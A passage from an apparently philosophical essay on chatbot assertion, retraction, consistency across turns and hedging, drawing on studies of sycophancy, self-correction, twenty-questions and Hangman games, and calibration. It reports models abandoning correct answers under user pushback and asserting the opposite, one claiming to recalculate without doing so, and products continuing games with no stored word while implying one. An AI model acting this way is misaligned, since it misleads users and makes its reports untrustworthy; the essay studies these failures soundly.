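Adding a multiple of *v* to the model's activity at the end of an answer reduced retractions almost to zero. Subtracting it made all three models retract more than 70 per cent of their answers, including true ones. Judging by the published numbers, Llama3.1-8B withdrew about 93 per cent of its false answers to the profession questions and 87 per cent of its true ones. Subtracting *v* therefore causes retraction, but mostly regardless of whether the model has grounds for it. Further training on examples worked better. It raised the share of false answers Llama withdrew on these questions to 85 per cent, and 78 per cent of the answers it then withdrew were false.

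Llama3.1-8B usually stopped as soon as it had given a name. A much simpler change, adding the word "is" after the name to make the model continue, also raised its recall on the profession questions to 57 per cent, but did not improve it on the celebrity questions. Size also helped, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama withdrew 53 per cent of its false answers without any intervention.

None of these models broke MacFarlane's duty to withdraw, because nobody had shown them that they were wrong. They also hadn't committed themselves, in that conversation, to any claim about where Clinton was born. Their failure is more like that of a clerk who says the museum is open, though he knows it closes on Mondays and would have remembered if he had stopped to think. People would call him careless and want to know what he says once someone reminds him.

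Yang and Jia left out models trained to reason at length, because these often reverse themselves and also explore alternatives needlessly. Later work suggests that the reversals improve answers less than they seem to. *First Try Matters* (2025) compares the first answer in such reasoning with the final one. The text after the first answer took up between 16.8 and 47.8 per cent of the total, yet it improved accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 per cent. Reversals may help more when the reasoning contains a real error. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), experimenters planted mistakes in the reasoning of several models, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 recovered far better than the rest.

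However, a model that writes "Wait, no" in its chain of thought usually isn't retracting a claim, because it hasn't yet told the user anything. It is like someone crossing out a line in a draft letter. A model that catches its mistake before replying has avoided a false assertion, which is better than retracting one, but we can't infer from this what it will do about a false claim that has already reached the user.

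### Withdrawing a true claim

A user who objects may also be mistaken, and models have often given way to such users. In the classic demonstration, the 2023 FlipFlop experiment, Philippe Laban and colleagues gave ten models seven classification tasks and then challenged their answers. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models changed 46 per cent of their answers after a bare "are you sure?" Their performance fell as a result. Those models are now several generations old.

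Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, tested whether seeing its own earlier answer makes a model less likely to change it. They asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. Before asking for a final answer, they usually showed the model an answer attributed to a fictitious second model with a stated accuracy. In half the conditions the first model could see its earlier answer, and in the other half they replaced that answer with "xx".

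Google's Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 32.5 per cent of the time when its earlier answer was hidden and 13.1 per cent when it was visible. When a second model disagreed, the rates were 85.0 and 39.2 per cent. In a simple task about even numbers, the experimenters presented a wrong answer as the model's own, and the model changed it 74.5 per cent of the time, so it wasn't merely copying the answer it could see.

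So an earlier answer in the context window has some influence on a model. But its presence also raised the model's confidence when there was no new evidence, and the fact that a speaker has said something is no reason to think it true.

The model also gave too much weight to disagreement. Suppose it is 80 per cent confident in answer *b*, and an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time chooses *a*. By Bayes' rule, its confidence in *b* should now be

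(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.63

The model should therefore keep its answer. When the earlier answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence moved on average about 2.6 times as far as it should under Bayes' rule. In this example, a drop of that size would leave the model's confidence at about 37 per cent, and the model would switch answers.

In the most recent measurements, Huang and Zhang (2026, *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*) ran about 760,000 replays of conversations with eleven models, some of them from 2026, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Each conversation contained a question, an answer the model was committed to, and one line of pushback. For comparison, they also ran the same conversation without the pushback, because a model may change its answer when simply asked again. Most of the models ran with reasoning switched off.

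Some of the lines asserted the opposite answer, and others only challenged the one given. On short moral dilemmas, how easily a model gave way to one kind of line barely predicted how it would respond to the other. A fairly confident opposing opinion raised GPT-5 mini's rate of switching by 38.1 percentage points, while a mild challenge raised it by 4.7. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the reverse pattern, with increases of 13.1 points for the opinion and 21.7 for the challenge. Claude Opus 5 didn't switch on any of these dilemmas, even where its answers had been divided. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 abandoned a verdict it had given 21 times out of 21, that pouring water on an open wound to clean it was acceptable, and switched to "wrong" after a user expressed a contrary opinion.

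Brandom wouldn't count a bare "Are you sure?" as a challenge, and some models do give way to it less often than to an objection that names an answer. Gupta and colleagues found a difference of 14 to 50 percentage points in three small open models. But the users weren't entitled to the answers they named, so Brandom wouldn't count their objections as challenges either.

When a model changes its answer to a moral dilemma, nobody can be certain that the change was a mistake. Huang and Zhang therefore also gave six of the models arithmetic problems, which have right and wrong answers. Under pressure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation. With most of the civil lines, the share of its replies that showed working rose from 15 per cent to between 70 and 91 per cent, and the great majority of those replies ended on the right answer. It gave up wrong answers far more readily than right ones.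 Claude Haiku 4.5 was more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one when the user stated the opposite opinion. In one exchange it wrote that it was recalculating, but it showed no calculation and switched from the correct side to the wrong one with a new false value.

A benchmark that counts only changed answers would treat Sonnet's corrections and Haiku's surrenders as the same behaviour.

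### Whether giving way is retracting

A model that withdraws any claim as soon as someone objects may still be retracting those claims. One might argue that it isn't, because a retraction responds to a reason, but people retract under pressure too. If someone takes back a true accusation because his employer threatens him, the retraction is unwarranted, but it still takes effect, and his colleagues can no longer quote him as standing by the accusation.

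The bigger problem is that Haiku went beyond withdrawing its answer and asserted the opposite, which a retraction doesn't require. The worst part of giving way is usually this kind of assertion, which the model isn't entitled to make. When a user says that the museum is closed, a chatbot that can't settle the matter may say, "Then I'm no longer sure." If it says, "You're right, it's closed," it has made a new claim for which it owes reasons, and the user now has what looks like independent support for his own mistake.

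A general readiness to give way does more damage than any single case of it, because hearers could no longer refer a doubter back to the speaker. A habit of bare assertion would have the same effect.

To find out whether a model is like this, one has to vary the pressure and the evidence separately. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) does so with two conditions. *Pressure independence* requires that the model's answers have the same probabilities whether or not someone with authority insists on a view, provided the question *Q* and the evidence *C* stay the same:

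π(· | pressure, *C*, *Q*) = π(· | no pressure, *C*, *Q*)

*Evidence responsiveness* requires a model's answers to change when the evidence does. A model that never changes its answers can meet the first condition without meeting this one, so Opus 5's steadiness on the dilemmas is not yet evidence that it would retract a claim when it should.

The first condition is too strict for most conversations. A user who says he is standing outside the locked museum is both pressing the chatbot and giving it evidence, and even a stranger's bare opinion deserves some weight if strangers are right more often than not. A reasonable version would require that insistence, rank and repetition count only as far as they are evidence about the facts. Many models don't meet it. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) compares five kinds of pressure on five models that handle images as well as text. Appeals to authority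 worked better than social pressure at first, but social pressure worked better when the user persisted, even though persistence is not evidence about what an image shows.

On arithmetic problems, Sonnet 4.6 came fairly close to retracting claims in response to reasons rather than pressure, and Haiku 4.5 did not. These results cover only two models and one kind of problem, and Huang and Zhang found that a model's behaviour on moral questions poorly predicted its behaviour on arithmetic.

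### Apologies

Chatbots often apologise when they give way. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) argue in *Chatbot apologies* that they can't really apologise. In one of their examples, a user opened a conversation with Microsoft Copilot by complaining that a wrong answer a few days earlier had cost him $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry and then asked what the topic had been.

Magnus and colleagues start from an ideal described by the philosopher Nick Smith. In a full apology, the speaker acknowledges what happened, accepts responsibility for it, feels regret and commits himself to doing better, among other things. Chatbots fall well short of this, but so do many human apologies, so the authors add three further arguments:

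- **Linguistic agency.** To apologise is to do something and not only to describe something, and it takes attitudes about oneself. A chatbot produces "I" because its training text was full of the word, and repeating other people's first-person sentences doesn't give it first-person beliefs.
- **Make-believe.** Users might pretend that a chatbot asserts things, as Mallory suggests, because the pretence helps them learn about the world. Pretending that it apologises tells them only about an imaginary character.
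- **Moral agency.** An apology repairs a relationship between parties who recognise each other as responsible and can change how they behave. A chatbot can't make plans or maintain such a relationship, and it tends to apologise whether or not the complaint has any basis.

The first argument depends on disputed claims about what language models can represent, as Magnus and colleagues acknowledge in the case of belief. The third is stronger, at least for the chatbots they discuss. Someone who apologises for everything, including what he didn't do, isn't taking responsibility for any of it. They allow that a chatbot could convey something useful if it refused to apologise for correct answers and apologised more for serious errors, though they still wouldn't count it as an agent that feels remorse.

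Even if all three arguments succeed, they don't show that chatbots can't retract. A clerk can take back what he said about Monday without feeling sorry or having wronged anyone. The second argument even supports the view that chatbots can retract, because a pretended retraction still gives the user information about the world, namely that he shouldn't rely on the earlier claim.

One of the paper's examples contains both apologies and a retraction. A chatbot running on Llama 3.1 refused to supply links and gave two bad excuses, apologising each time. When the user persisted, it replied, "I shouldn't have made any claims about copyright infringement or neutrality", and apologised again. Only this third reply retracted anything. It told the user which claims the chatbot was giving up, information the user could use even while ignoring the apology.

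### Whether a model treats its earlier words as its own

A speaker can retract a claim only if he treats it as his own. A clerk whose signature was forged on a notice would say that he never wrote it, rather than retract it. Experimenters can put a chatbot in a similar position by writing part of its reply.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", as Claude's answer and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually called the word an accident. In other runs, Lindsey also added the internal pattern for "bread" to the model's earlier activity, as if it had already been thinking of bread. Claude was then more likely to accept the word as intended, and it made up a reason for it. This suggests that Claude's reply depended partly on its earlier internal state,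 not only on how odd the word looked. Lindsey stresses that such introspective abilities are unreliable.

A speaker can be committed to a word he didn't mean, though. A clerk who says "Monday" when he meant "Tuesday" still has to take it back, because the visitor heard "Monday". The test is better at distinguishing forged utterances from genuine ones than at showing that a model accepts responsibility for the genuine ones.

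Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, studied how models treat errors that appear to be their own. They planted a false step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In other runs they repeated the step in a message from the user, a tool or a memory store. Llama-3.3-70B never openly rejected the arithmetic errors that appeared only in its own reasoning, but it openly rejected 87 per cent of them when they also appeared as a memory. Models often reached the right answer without mentioning the false step (silent replacement). Part of the improvement came from setting the claim apart from the surrounding text, not from labelling its source. The contrast was also weaker in the two reasoning models, which openly rejected 77 and 53 per cent of the arithmetic errors in their own reasoning.

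Whether a model admits failure can also depend on chance differences in training. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model 20 times on number puzzles, rewarding only correct solutions. The resulting models solved between 34 and 49 per cent of the puzzles, but admitted between 26 and 90 per cent of their failures. In one test, ten runs continued from the same saved midpoint and differed only in later random sampling, yet their final admission rates ranged from 11 to 88 per cent.

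A developer can instead reward the model for admitting what it did wrong. OpenAI researchers led by Manas Joglekar tried this in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025). After its main answer, a version of GPT-5 wrote a confession, a report on whether it had followed its instructions. The reward for the confession depended only on its honesty, and nothing the model confessed could lower the reward for its answer. When the model had misled the user or left out a shortcoming, it often confessed, and training made its confessions modestly more honest.

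A model can confess only what it detects, so it may well fail to report false answers that it momentarily treats as true, like those Yang and Jia studied. A confession also does not by itself retract a claim. If the chatbot tells the user that the museum opens on Mondays and admits in a separate report that it never checked, the claim about Monday stands until someone passes the admission on to him.

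## Consistency across the turns of a conversation

If a chatbot tells a user that a museum opens on Mondays, anything else it says about Monday should be consistent with that claim until it withdraws the claim. Pressure from the user can make a chatbot abandon an earlier claim, but it may also contradict one when nobody has objected, and then the user may not notice.

### Four failures

The clearest failure of consistency is a contradiction. For example, a user asks whether the museum opens on Mondays, and the chatbot says it opens at ten. Later he asks what he can't do on a Monday, and the chatbot says he can't visit the museum because it's closed.

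A chatbot can also deny a consequence of what it said earlier. Suppose it tells a user that all city-run museums close on Mondays, and later that the city runs the museum by the river. When he proposes going there on Monday, it replies, "Good idea, it'll be open and quiet." No two of these replies contradict each other, but the three can't all be true.

*Drift* is an unacknowledged change in what the chatbot claims, which may or may not be a contradiction. The user asks why the museum has lost visitors, and the chatbot replies that the ticket price was the primary factor. When he asks for a summary, it says that the price was one of several factors. The two statements are compatible, since a primary factor can be one of several, but the user can't tell whether the chatbot still ranks the price first. *RankJudge* (2026), which generates flawed conversations for testing automatic judges, lists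 this change of wording as a subtle self-contradiction.

Finally, a chatbot may be able to repeat a rule that it has stopped applying. Suppose a user says, "Don't suggest anything over €20," and the chatbot agrees. An hour later it recommends a €35 boat tour, but when the user asks what limit he set, it answers correctly.

The contradiction and the denied consequence both breach a commitment, because the chatbot has claimed things that can't all be true and has withdrawn none of them. Drift is a breach if the chatbot has dropped a claim without telling the user, but not if its summary was merely vague. The user can find out which by asking, "Do you still think the price was the main reason?", since a yes would mean the chatbot hadn't dropped the claim. In the boat tour case, the user set the limit, so the chatbot never asserted it. But the chatbot agreed to it, which is more like making a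 promise, and the recommendation breaks that agreement.

Forgetting could cause all four failures. In a long conversation, for example, the software may have dropped the message about the limit from the context window. A clerk who forgets what he told a visitor an hour ago is still bound by it, though she may blame him less. Forgetting therefore excuses a breach without cancelling the commitment, and it is no excuse if the chatbot can still state the limit.

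### Why earlier text doesn't control later text

The claim about Monday influences later replies as long as it is in the context window. But nothing in the network's calculation checks a reply against the claim and blocks the reply if it contradicts the claim. Training on mostly coherent text only makes a contradiction less likely. The latest request, the rest of the window and the usual wording of replies to such requests also influence the reply, and they can outweigh the claim. And because the software picks words partly at random, an unlikely word can begin a sentence that contradicts the claim.

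Repeating a rule is also easier than following it. To restate the rule "answer in exactly forty words", a model only has to copy a phrase, but to follow it, the model has to keep count while it produces the answer. In conversations of 50 turns, Zhu and Yuan (2026, *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*) found that six models restated their numerical rules correctly every time but followed them only 79.2 per cent of the time. Every failure involved counting something within the reply.

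### Rules and facts from the user

The main benchmark in the same paper, StateTrack-Bench, tests how long models keep following a rule. In each conversation, the user sets a rule, such as "answer in exactly three bullet points", and then asks related questions without mentioning it again. Some questions invite a longer answer. At some point between turns 3 and 12, a judge model checks whether the reply does what the user has just asked and obeys the rule.

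Each of seven models took 125 such tests. DeepSeek-v4-Flash passed them all, five others passed between 90.4 and 98.4 per cent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 62.4 per cent. The average pass rate was almost the same at turn 12 as at turn 3, although Gemini's fell from 64 to 54 per cent. After each of the 79 failures, Zhu and Yuan asked the model, in a copy of the conversation, to list its instructions. In 70 cases it could state the rule.

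That percentage is uncertain because Gemini accounts for 47 of the 79 failures, and a reply could fail by answering the question badly even if it kept the rule. In a smaller check with ten replies per model, Gemini never restated its rule correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so only once. In another reply, Claude obeyed the rule but refused to say what it was. The main result is good evidence that models break rules they can repeat, but not of how often they do so.

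Reminding the models helped only partly. When the experimenters restated the rule after a failure, Gemini recovered fully in 53.2 per cent of cases and not at all in 19.1 per cent. The other models that had failed recovered fully at least two thirds of the time, though none had failed more than 12 times.

*Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (Kawada, 2026) tested four open-weight models on 816 puzzles about schedules, seating plans and logic grids. Each turn added up to three constraints, and the model had to give a complete solution that satisfied all the constraints so far. The system kept a list of the constraints, and a solver checked whether they could all be satisfied together and whether the model's solution satisfied them. Kawada calls it a contradiction when the listed constraints can't all be satisfied, and drift when they can be but the model's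 solution violates them. By this definition, an assistant that confirms that Bob is not on Tuesday and then schedules him for Tuesday has drifted, although most people would say it had contradicted itself.

In the most successful setup, the model received feedback about its errors and could try again twice. Of the remaining errors, 98 to 100 per cent were drift and at most 1.9 per cent were contradictions. Kawada concludes that after such feedback models rarely contradict themselves but still forget.

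It isn't clear that the feedback made contradictions rare. Every puzzle had a solution, so the list could become impossible to satisfy only if the system added something the user hadn't required. The solver flagged an impossible list 219 times, including retries, compared with more than 34,000 solutions that broke a list that could be satisfied. Kawada has no matching count for the setups without feedback.

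The models may not have forgotten anything either. The largest, gpt-oss-120b, fell from 93 per cent correct at the first turn to 40 per cent at the tenth, but a typical puzzle ended with about twelve constraints. If a model obeyed each constraint 93 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it would obey all twelve with a probability of only

0.93¹² ≈ 0.42

So the puzzles may simply have become harder as they grew.

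Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) could tell these explanations apart in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* because they gave models the same task both all at once and in pieces. In one problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to have 60. When the problem is divided, the model may not learn about the melting until the last message. If it has already answered "three hours", it then has to take that back and say "five".

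Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on six kinds of task in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Performance was on average 39 per cent lower when a task was given in pieces over several messages than when it was given in full at the start. When the same pieces were given together in a single message, the models kept about 95 per cent of their original performance, so the drop isn't explained by the rewording or the difficulty of the task. The best runs got only somewhat worse, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. Laban and colleagues report that models tended to propose a complete answer too early, fill in the missing details with guesses, and then rely too heavily on that answer. Models also gave too much weight to the first and last messages and too little to those in between. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

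Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the cause is a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, rather than a lack of ability. On either explanation, the model has given an early answer that it ought to withdraw once the user supplies the missing facts.

Here the earlier text has too much influence on what follows, which is nearly the opposite of drift. A model that still answers "three hours" after being told about the melting is consistent, but it should have withdrawn that answer.

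### The model's own claims

In these studies, the user supplies the rules and the facts. A chatbot that breaks a price limit has failed to follow an instruction, which is different from going back on a claim it made about the world.

*Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (2023) compared pairs of factual sentences that a model had produced for the same context, rather than statements from different turns of a conversation. In 63.1 per cent of the contradictory pairs from ChatGPT, both sentences were false. A user who catches a chatbot contradicting itself therefore can't assume that one of the two claims is right.

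*Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing commitment. Part of this benchmark for spoken conversation measures whether a model drops its earlier facts, opinions or persona without justification, sometimes after the user has questioned them. Models passed 33.3 per cent of these tests in shorter conversations but 20.0 per cent when the user's recordings totalled three to five minutes.

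These rates don't measure how often models contradict themselves in ordinary use, because the contributors set out to make a model fail and kept the conversations in which they succeeded. The benchmark then gives other models each conversation up to the point of failure. It therefore tests whether a model stays consistent with claims that a different model produced, and a person in that position could fairly deny having made them.

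### A secret object

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a case in which a chatbot's answers are consistent with one another but something is still wrong. In twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. Suppose the chatbot says it has thought of an object, then tells the user that the object isn't alive, is smaller than a car and is kept indoors. When the user gives up, the chatbot says the object was a lamp.

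Shanahan and colleagues argue that the chatbot need not have chosen any object. It can make each answer fit the previous ones, which narrows the set of possible objects without the chatbot ever picking one. Many chat programs let the user regenerate the last reply. If theichatbot first said "lamp", the new reply may be "teapot", which fits the earlier answers equally well. A human player who had thought of a lamp would say "lamp" every time, if we could rewind the conversation and ask again. Different answers are therefore evidence that the chatbot had not chosen an object. If it says "lamp" every time, however, it may have chosen a lamp at the start, or "lamp" may simply be the most probable word at the end.

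If the chatbot had not chosen an object, "I've thought of something" was false, and so was "It was a lamp", at least as a report of what it had chosen. But someone who only tracks the answers will find nothing wrong, because the answers never contradict each other and the user has no fact outside the conversation to check them against. Consistency is therefore not enough to show that a speaker's claims are about anything.

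*Multi-Turn Puzzles* (Badola, Simon and colleagues, 2025) includes a twenty-questions task in which a model is supposed to pick a secret word from a list of 80 to 100 nouns and then answer a simulated user's questions. Some of the questions are traps, such as a guess at a word that earlier answers have ruled out. The model loses only if it contradicts itself, so it could win every game without ever picking a word. Gemini 2.0 Pro stayed consistent in 95.5 per cent of 400 games, and the cheaper Flash and Flash-Lite versions in 91.2 and 82.5 per cent.

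In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) tested whether models keep to a secret word. They had four open-weight models host Hangman, a game in which a player guesses a hidden word letter by letter. After four turns, they made several copies of the conversation. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal its word. In the others, they asked whether the word was a particular candidate that fitted the letters so far. A model passed if it said yes to the word it had revealed and no to all the others. With access only to the visible conversation, the models passed in 2 to 12 per cent of games.

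Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that a model in this position can't do the job. Let *H* be the conversation so far, and suppose that it fits both "planet" and "puzzle". The player guesses the letter A. If the word is "planet", the rules require a yes, and if it is "puzzle", they require a no. But the model's reply depends only on what is visible:

*y* ~ π(· | *H*, "A")

These probabilities are the same whichever word is the secret, so they can't guarantee a yes for one word and a no for the other. The proof assumes that the model might have chosen either word. A model that always chose "planet" after the same opening message could play correctly without a hidden record, though regular players would soon learn the word.

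### Writing in private

In November 2025, Baldelli and colleagues tried Hangman in three commercial chat products. Gemini 3 displayed a summary of its reasoning, which showed that it had chosen the word "galaxy". When the player asked whether the word contained an A, Gemini answered no, and its reasoning now gave the word as "jungle". Unlike the chatbot in the lamp example, Gemini had chosen a word, but standard chat software discarded the reasoning after each turn, so "I'm thinking of a word" would have been true when the game began but false one message later. All three products continued the game without a stored word and admitted this only when the player pressed them.

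The remedy is to give the model a note that the player can't see. When the software had each of the four models update this note at every turn, they passed between 76 and 100 per cent of the Hangman games. Existing memory tools helped very little because they store what the participants have said, which doesn't include the secret word. The note was less reliable in a task where the model plays a patient with a hidden illness for a medical student to diagnose, with pass rates from 18 to 96 per cent.

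A private note gives the chatbot's answers something to be true or false about, but the player can't check them against it. A model that rewrites its note at every turn could also change the object without the player noticing. Shanahan and colleagues mention the alternative of recording the object in the visible conversation in coded form. If the player received the key at the end, he could decode the record and hold the chatbot to its choice.

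### Keeping a record of claims

The same idea might help with ordinary claims, since software could keep a list of what the chatbot has said and place it in the context window at every turn. Most of the evidence comes from lists of the user's rules, and it suggests that a list alone isn't enough. In Kawada's puzzles, showing the models the running list made two slightly worse and two slightly better. Having a solver check each solution and send back the errors beat the best method without a solver in every case, by 1.8 to 15 percentage points. Repetition alone also did little for the models Laban and colleagues tested. Restating all the earlier information in every message raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 65.3, compared with 93.0 when it had the full instructions at the start.

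Zhu and Yuan reminded the model at every turn, checked its reply, and allowed up to two retries. This raised Gemini's pass rate at turn 12 from 54.0 to 78.4 per cent. They then tested what happens when the user changes or cancels a rule. Without a list of rules, the models wrongly followed the old rule in 1 of 35 tests. They followed it in 26 tests when the list still contained the old rule, and in none when the list was up to date.

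A list of the chatbot's own claims would have the same problem with retractions. If the chatbot retracts its claim about Monday but the claim stays on the list, the software may bring the error back. The list would need a way to remove statements, as Hamblin's commitment stores have. Ordinary claims would also be harder to check than puzzle constraints, because the software would have to work out what follows from sentences such as "All city-run museums close on Mondays".

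### How much consistency a commitment needs

People contradict themselves and remain bound by what they said, so an occasional contradiction can't show that a chatbot has no commitments. At the other extreme, suppose that a chatbot silently reverses its position on Monday opening with probability *q* at each turn. The probability that it has its original position after *n* turns is

½ (1 + (1 − 2*q*)ⁿ)

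If *q* is 1 per cent, the probability that the chatbot's answer after twelve turns matches its original one is about 89 per cent. If *q* is 20 per cent, the probability is almost one half, and knowing the original answer no longer helps the user predict the present one. Even if the chatbot is still bound by its original answer, because a commitment is a status and not a forecast, it would be bound by the opposite answer too, and neither would give the user a reason to plan his Monday one way or the other.

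Changing a claim leaves listeners unsure what a speaker stands by only if the speaker doesn't acknowledge the change. A clerk who changes his mind five times in an afternoon is a poor source, but if he says so each time, the visitor always knows which claim he currently stands by. So there is probably no single error rate above which a chatbot stops having commitments. A chatbot that often contradicts itself may still have them if, when a user quotes two conflicting statements back to it, it reliably says which one it gives up. If it instead agrees with whichever statement the user quoted last, the user can't hold it to either, even if it rarely contradicts itself when unchallenged.

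## Hedges, confidence markers and degrees of commitment

A chatbot with weak evidence that a museum is open on Mondays can still answer, "The museum is probably open on Mondays." If the museum turns out to be closed, the chatbot has less to retract than if it had left out "probably". How much less depends on how "probably" functions in the sentence.

### Three readings of "probably"

The chatbot might be fully asserting a claim about how probable it is that the museum is open. It might be asserting that the museum is open, but with weaker commitment. Or it might be reporting its evidence, like a clerk who says "Going by the website, it's open."

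Benton and van Elswyk show in *Hedged Assertion* (2020) that the same hedged sentence can be about a probability in one conversation and about what happened in another. If someone asks "Who probably left the party?" and hears "Jane probably left the party", an opponent has to argue that Jane's leaving is improbable. If the question is "Who left the party?", an opponent can reply to the same answer, "That's false. Only Jack left the party." Users mostly ask chatbots questions of the second kind, such as whether a museum is open, not how probable it is, so the second reading is usually the natural one.

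*Weak Assertion* (Incurvati and Schlöder 2019) gives an example that counts against taking the third reading as the usual one. Alice can't find her keys, Bob says that they might be in the car, and Alice replies that they aren't and that she has just checked. If Bob had only reported that his evidence left this possibility open, Alice would have had nothing to disagree with, since his report was true. The example uses "might", but a user standing outside the locked museum would disagree with a claim containing "probably" in the same way. A speaker who wants the third reading normally has to add something like "going by the website".

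The readings differ in what a user may demand and in what would show the chatbot to be wrong:

| Reading | A fitting challenge | What defeats the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Full commitment to a claim about probability | "Why is it more likely to be open than closed?" | Showing that it isn't likely |
| Weaker commitment to "it's open" | "What makes you think it's open?" | Showing that it's closed |
| Report of the evidence | "Where did you read that?" | Showing that the chatbot has no such evidence, or that the evidence points the other way |

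Suppose the museum turns out to be closed on Mondays. On the first reading, the chatbot may still have been right on Saturday, since unlikely things sometimes happen. On the third, its report about the website may still be accurate. It has to withdraw what it said only on the second reading. In that case, "I only said *probably*" is a fair reply to blame but not a reason to keep the claim.

A weaker commitment still brings a duty to give reasons, though a lighter one. After "Probably, the museum is open", the question "How do you know?" is out of place, because the speaker hasn't claimed to know. According to van Elswyk's *Hedged testimony*, the appropriate question is why that is probable for the speaker.

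### What a hedge takes away

Benton and van Elswyk think that hedges weaken a commitment by conveying that the speaker doesn't know. "The museum is open, I believe, but I don't know that it is" sounds fine, but it sounds wrong without "I believe", because a speaker who makes the unhedged claim presents themselves as knowing it.

Because of this explanation, Benton and van Elswyk doubt that commitment theories can account for hedging. In a theory like MacFarlane's, asserting something means taking on duties, and anything the speaker reveals about his own knowledge is a by-product. They don't see why a hedge, which changes what the speaker reveals, should also change his duties.

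A commitment theorist can answer that hedges change the speaker's duties directly. Van Elswyk's observations support this, since a hedge affects both which challenges are fitting and how far a hearer can refer challenges back to the speaker. If a clerk says it's possible that the museum is open, and a visitor then tells her companion flatly that it is, the visitor can't refer the companion's doubts to the clerk, because she can do that only for a claim no stronger than the one she heard. In Brandom's terms, the clerk has taken on less responsibility and given less authority, as one would expect if the two go together.

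Van Elswyk suggests that people reduce their duties with phrases about their state of mind, such as "I think", because hearers need to know how risky it is to rely on a claim. Commitment theorists can accept this explanation, but it implies that if speakers use hedges to inform hearers about their position, a chatbot's hedge will misinform hearers when it has no connection to anything in the model.

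Incurvati and Schlöder describe an even smaller commitment. They argue that someone who says "Perhaps the museum is open" makes a *weak assertion*, which keeps the claim that the museum is closed out of the common ground without committing the speaker to its being open. That is why "Perhaps X or Y will win the election. In fact, neither of them will" sounds contradictory. They conjecture that "probably" works in a similar way, though it must do more than "perhaps", because a speaker can coherently say that the museum is perhaps open and perhaps closed, but not that it is probably open and probably closed.

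Hedging can be explained without partial commitments. A clerk who says the museum is "probably" open is fully obliged to defend a weaker claim, which takes less evidence, rather than partly obliged to defend the claim that it is open.

### What misplaced confidence costs a person

A speaker can also strengthen a claim with a word such as "certainly". Anyone can say this word, so hearers need some reason to give it weight. In *Confidence as an expression of commitment* (2017), Vullioud, Clément and colleagues suggested that the reason is that a speaker who sounds confident commits herself more and stands to lose more if her message proves unreliable.

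In the first three experiments, participants received the same advice from a confident adviser and a hesitant one. They were more likely to follow the confident adviser, but once they learned that the advice was bad, they trusted the hesitant adviser more. Both had made the same mistake, so the mistake alone can't explain the difference in trust.

The third and fourth experiments tested whether it mattered why people had followed the advice. Participants chose between two advisers who differed in either confidence or competence, and they followed the more confident or more competent one. When the advice turned out to be bad, trust in the confident adviser fell further than trust in the competent one. So a speaker seems to lose extra trust for misplaced confidence when that confidence was the hearer's reason for believing her.

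With a chatbot, this mechanism is weaker. A user who crosses town because the chatbot said "certainly" and finds the doors locked may trust it less, but the next user gets the same "certainly" without knowing about his trip. His distrust also doesn't change the network, though if enough users leave, the company loses money and has a reason to train the model differently. A model's confident words therefore have to be made reliable largely through training and testing, before anyone relies on them.

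### Calibration and faithful wording

Researchers test confidence in two main ways. The older test is *calibration*. A speaker is calibrated if, among the answers she gives with confidence *p*, the share that is correct is also *p*:

P(correct | confidence = *p*) = *p*

Calibration is a property of many answers together, so a well-calibrated model can still lack *discrimination*, the ability to give higher confidence to correct answers than to wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a model that has 60 per cent confidence in every answer and is right 60 per cent of the time. This model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check.

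The other test is whether a model's wording matches its own uncertainty. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, turned this into a number. They put the same question to a model 20 more times and counted how many of the new answers contradicted the original one:

confidence = 1 − (contradicting answers / new answers)

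They then had a language model estimate the *decisiveness* of the original answer, which is the probability that a reader would give the claim, judging by the wording alone. For an answer with one claim, the faithfulness is

1 − |decisiveness − confidence|

Suppose two models both reply, "The museum is certainly open on Mondays." In ten further samples, the first model gives the same answer nine times and the second gives it four times, and the rest contradict it. If readers take "certainly" to mean a probability of 1, the first reply has a faithfulness of 0.9 and the second 0.4. The second model could have scored 1 with a phrase that readers take to mean a probability of 0.4, perhaps "It may be open, but I rather doubt it."

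The second model's "certainly" misleads users about how reliably the model will maintain the claim. A user who hears it will feel free to tell a companion that the museum is open and to refer her doubts to the chatbot. But if she asks the chatbot herself, it will probably contradict him.

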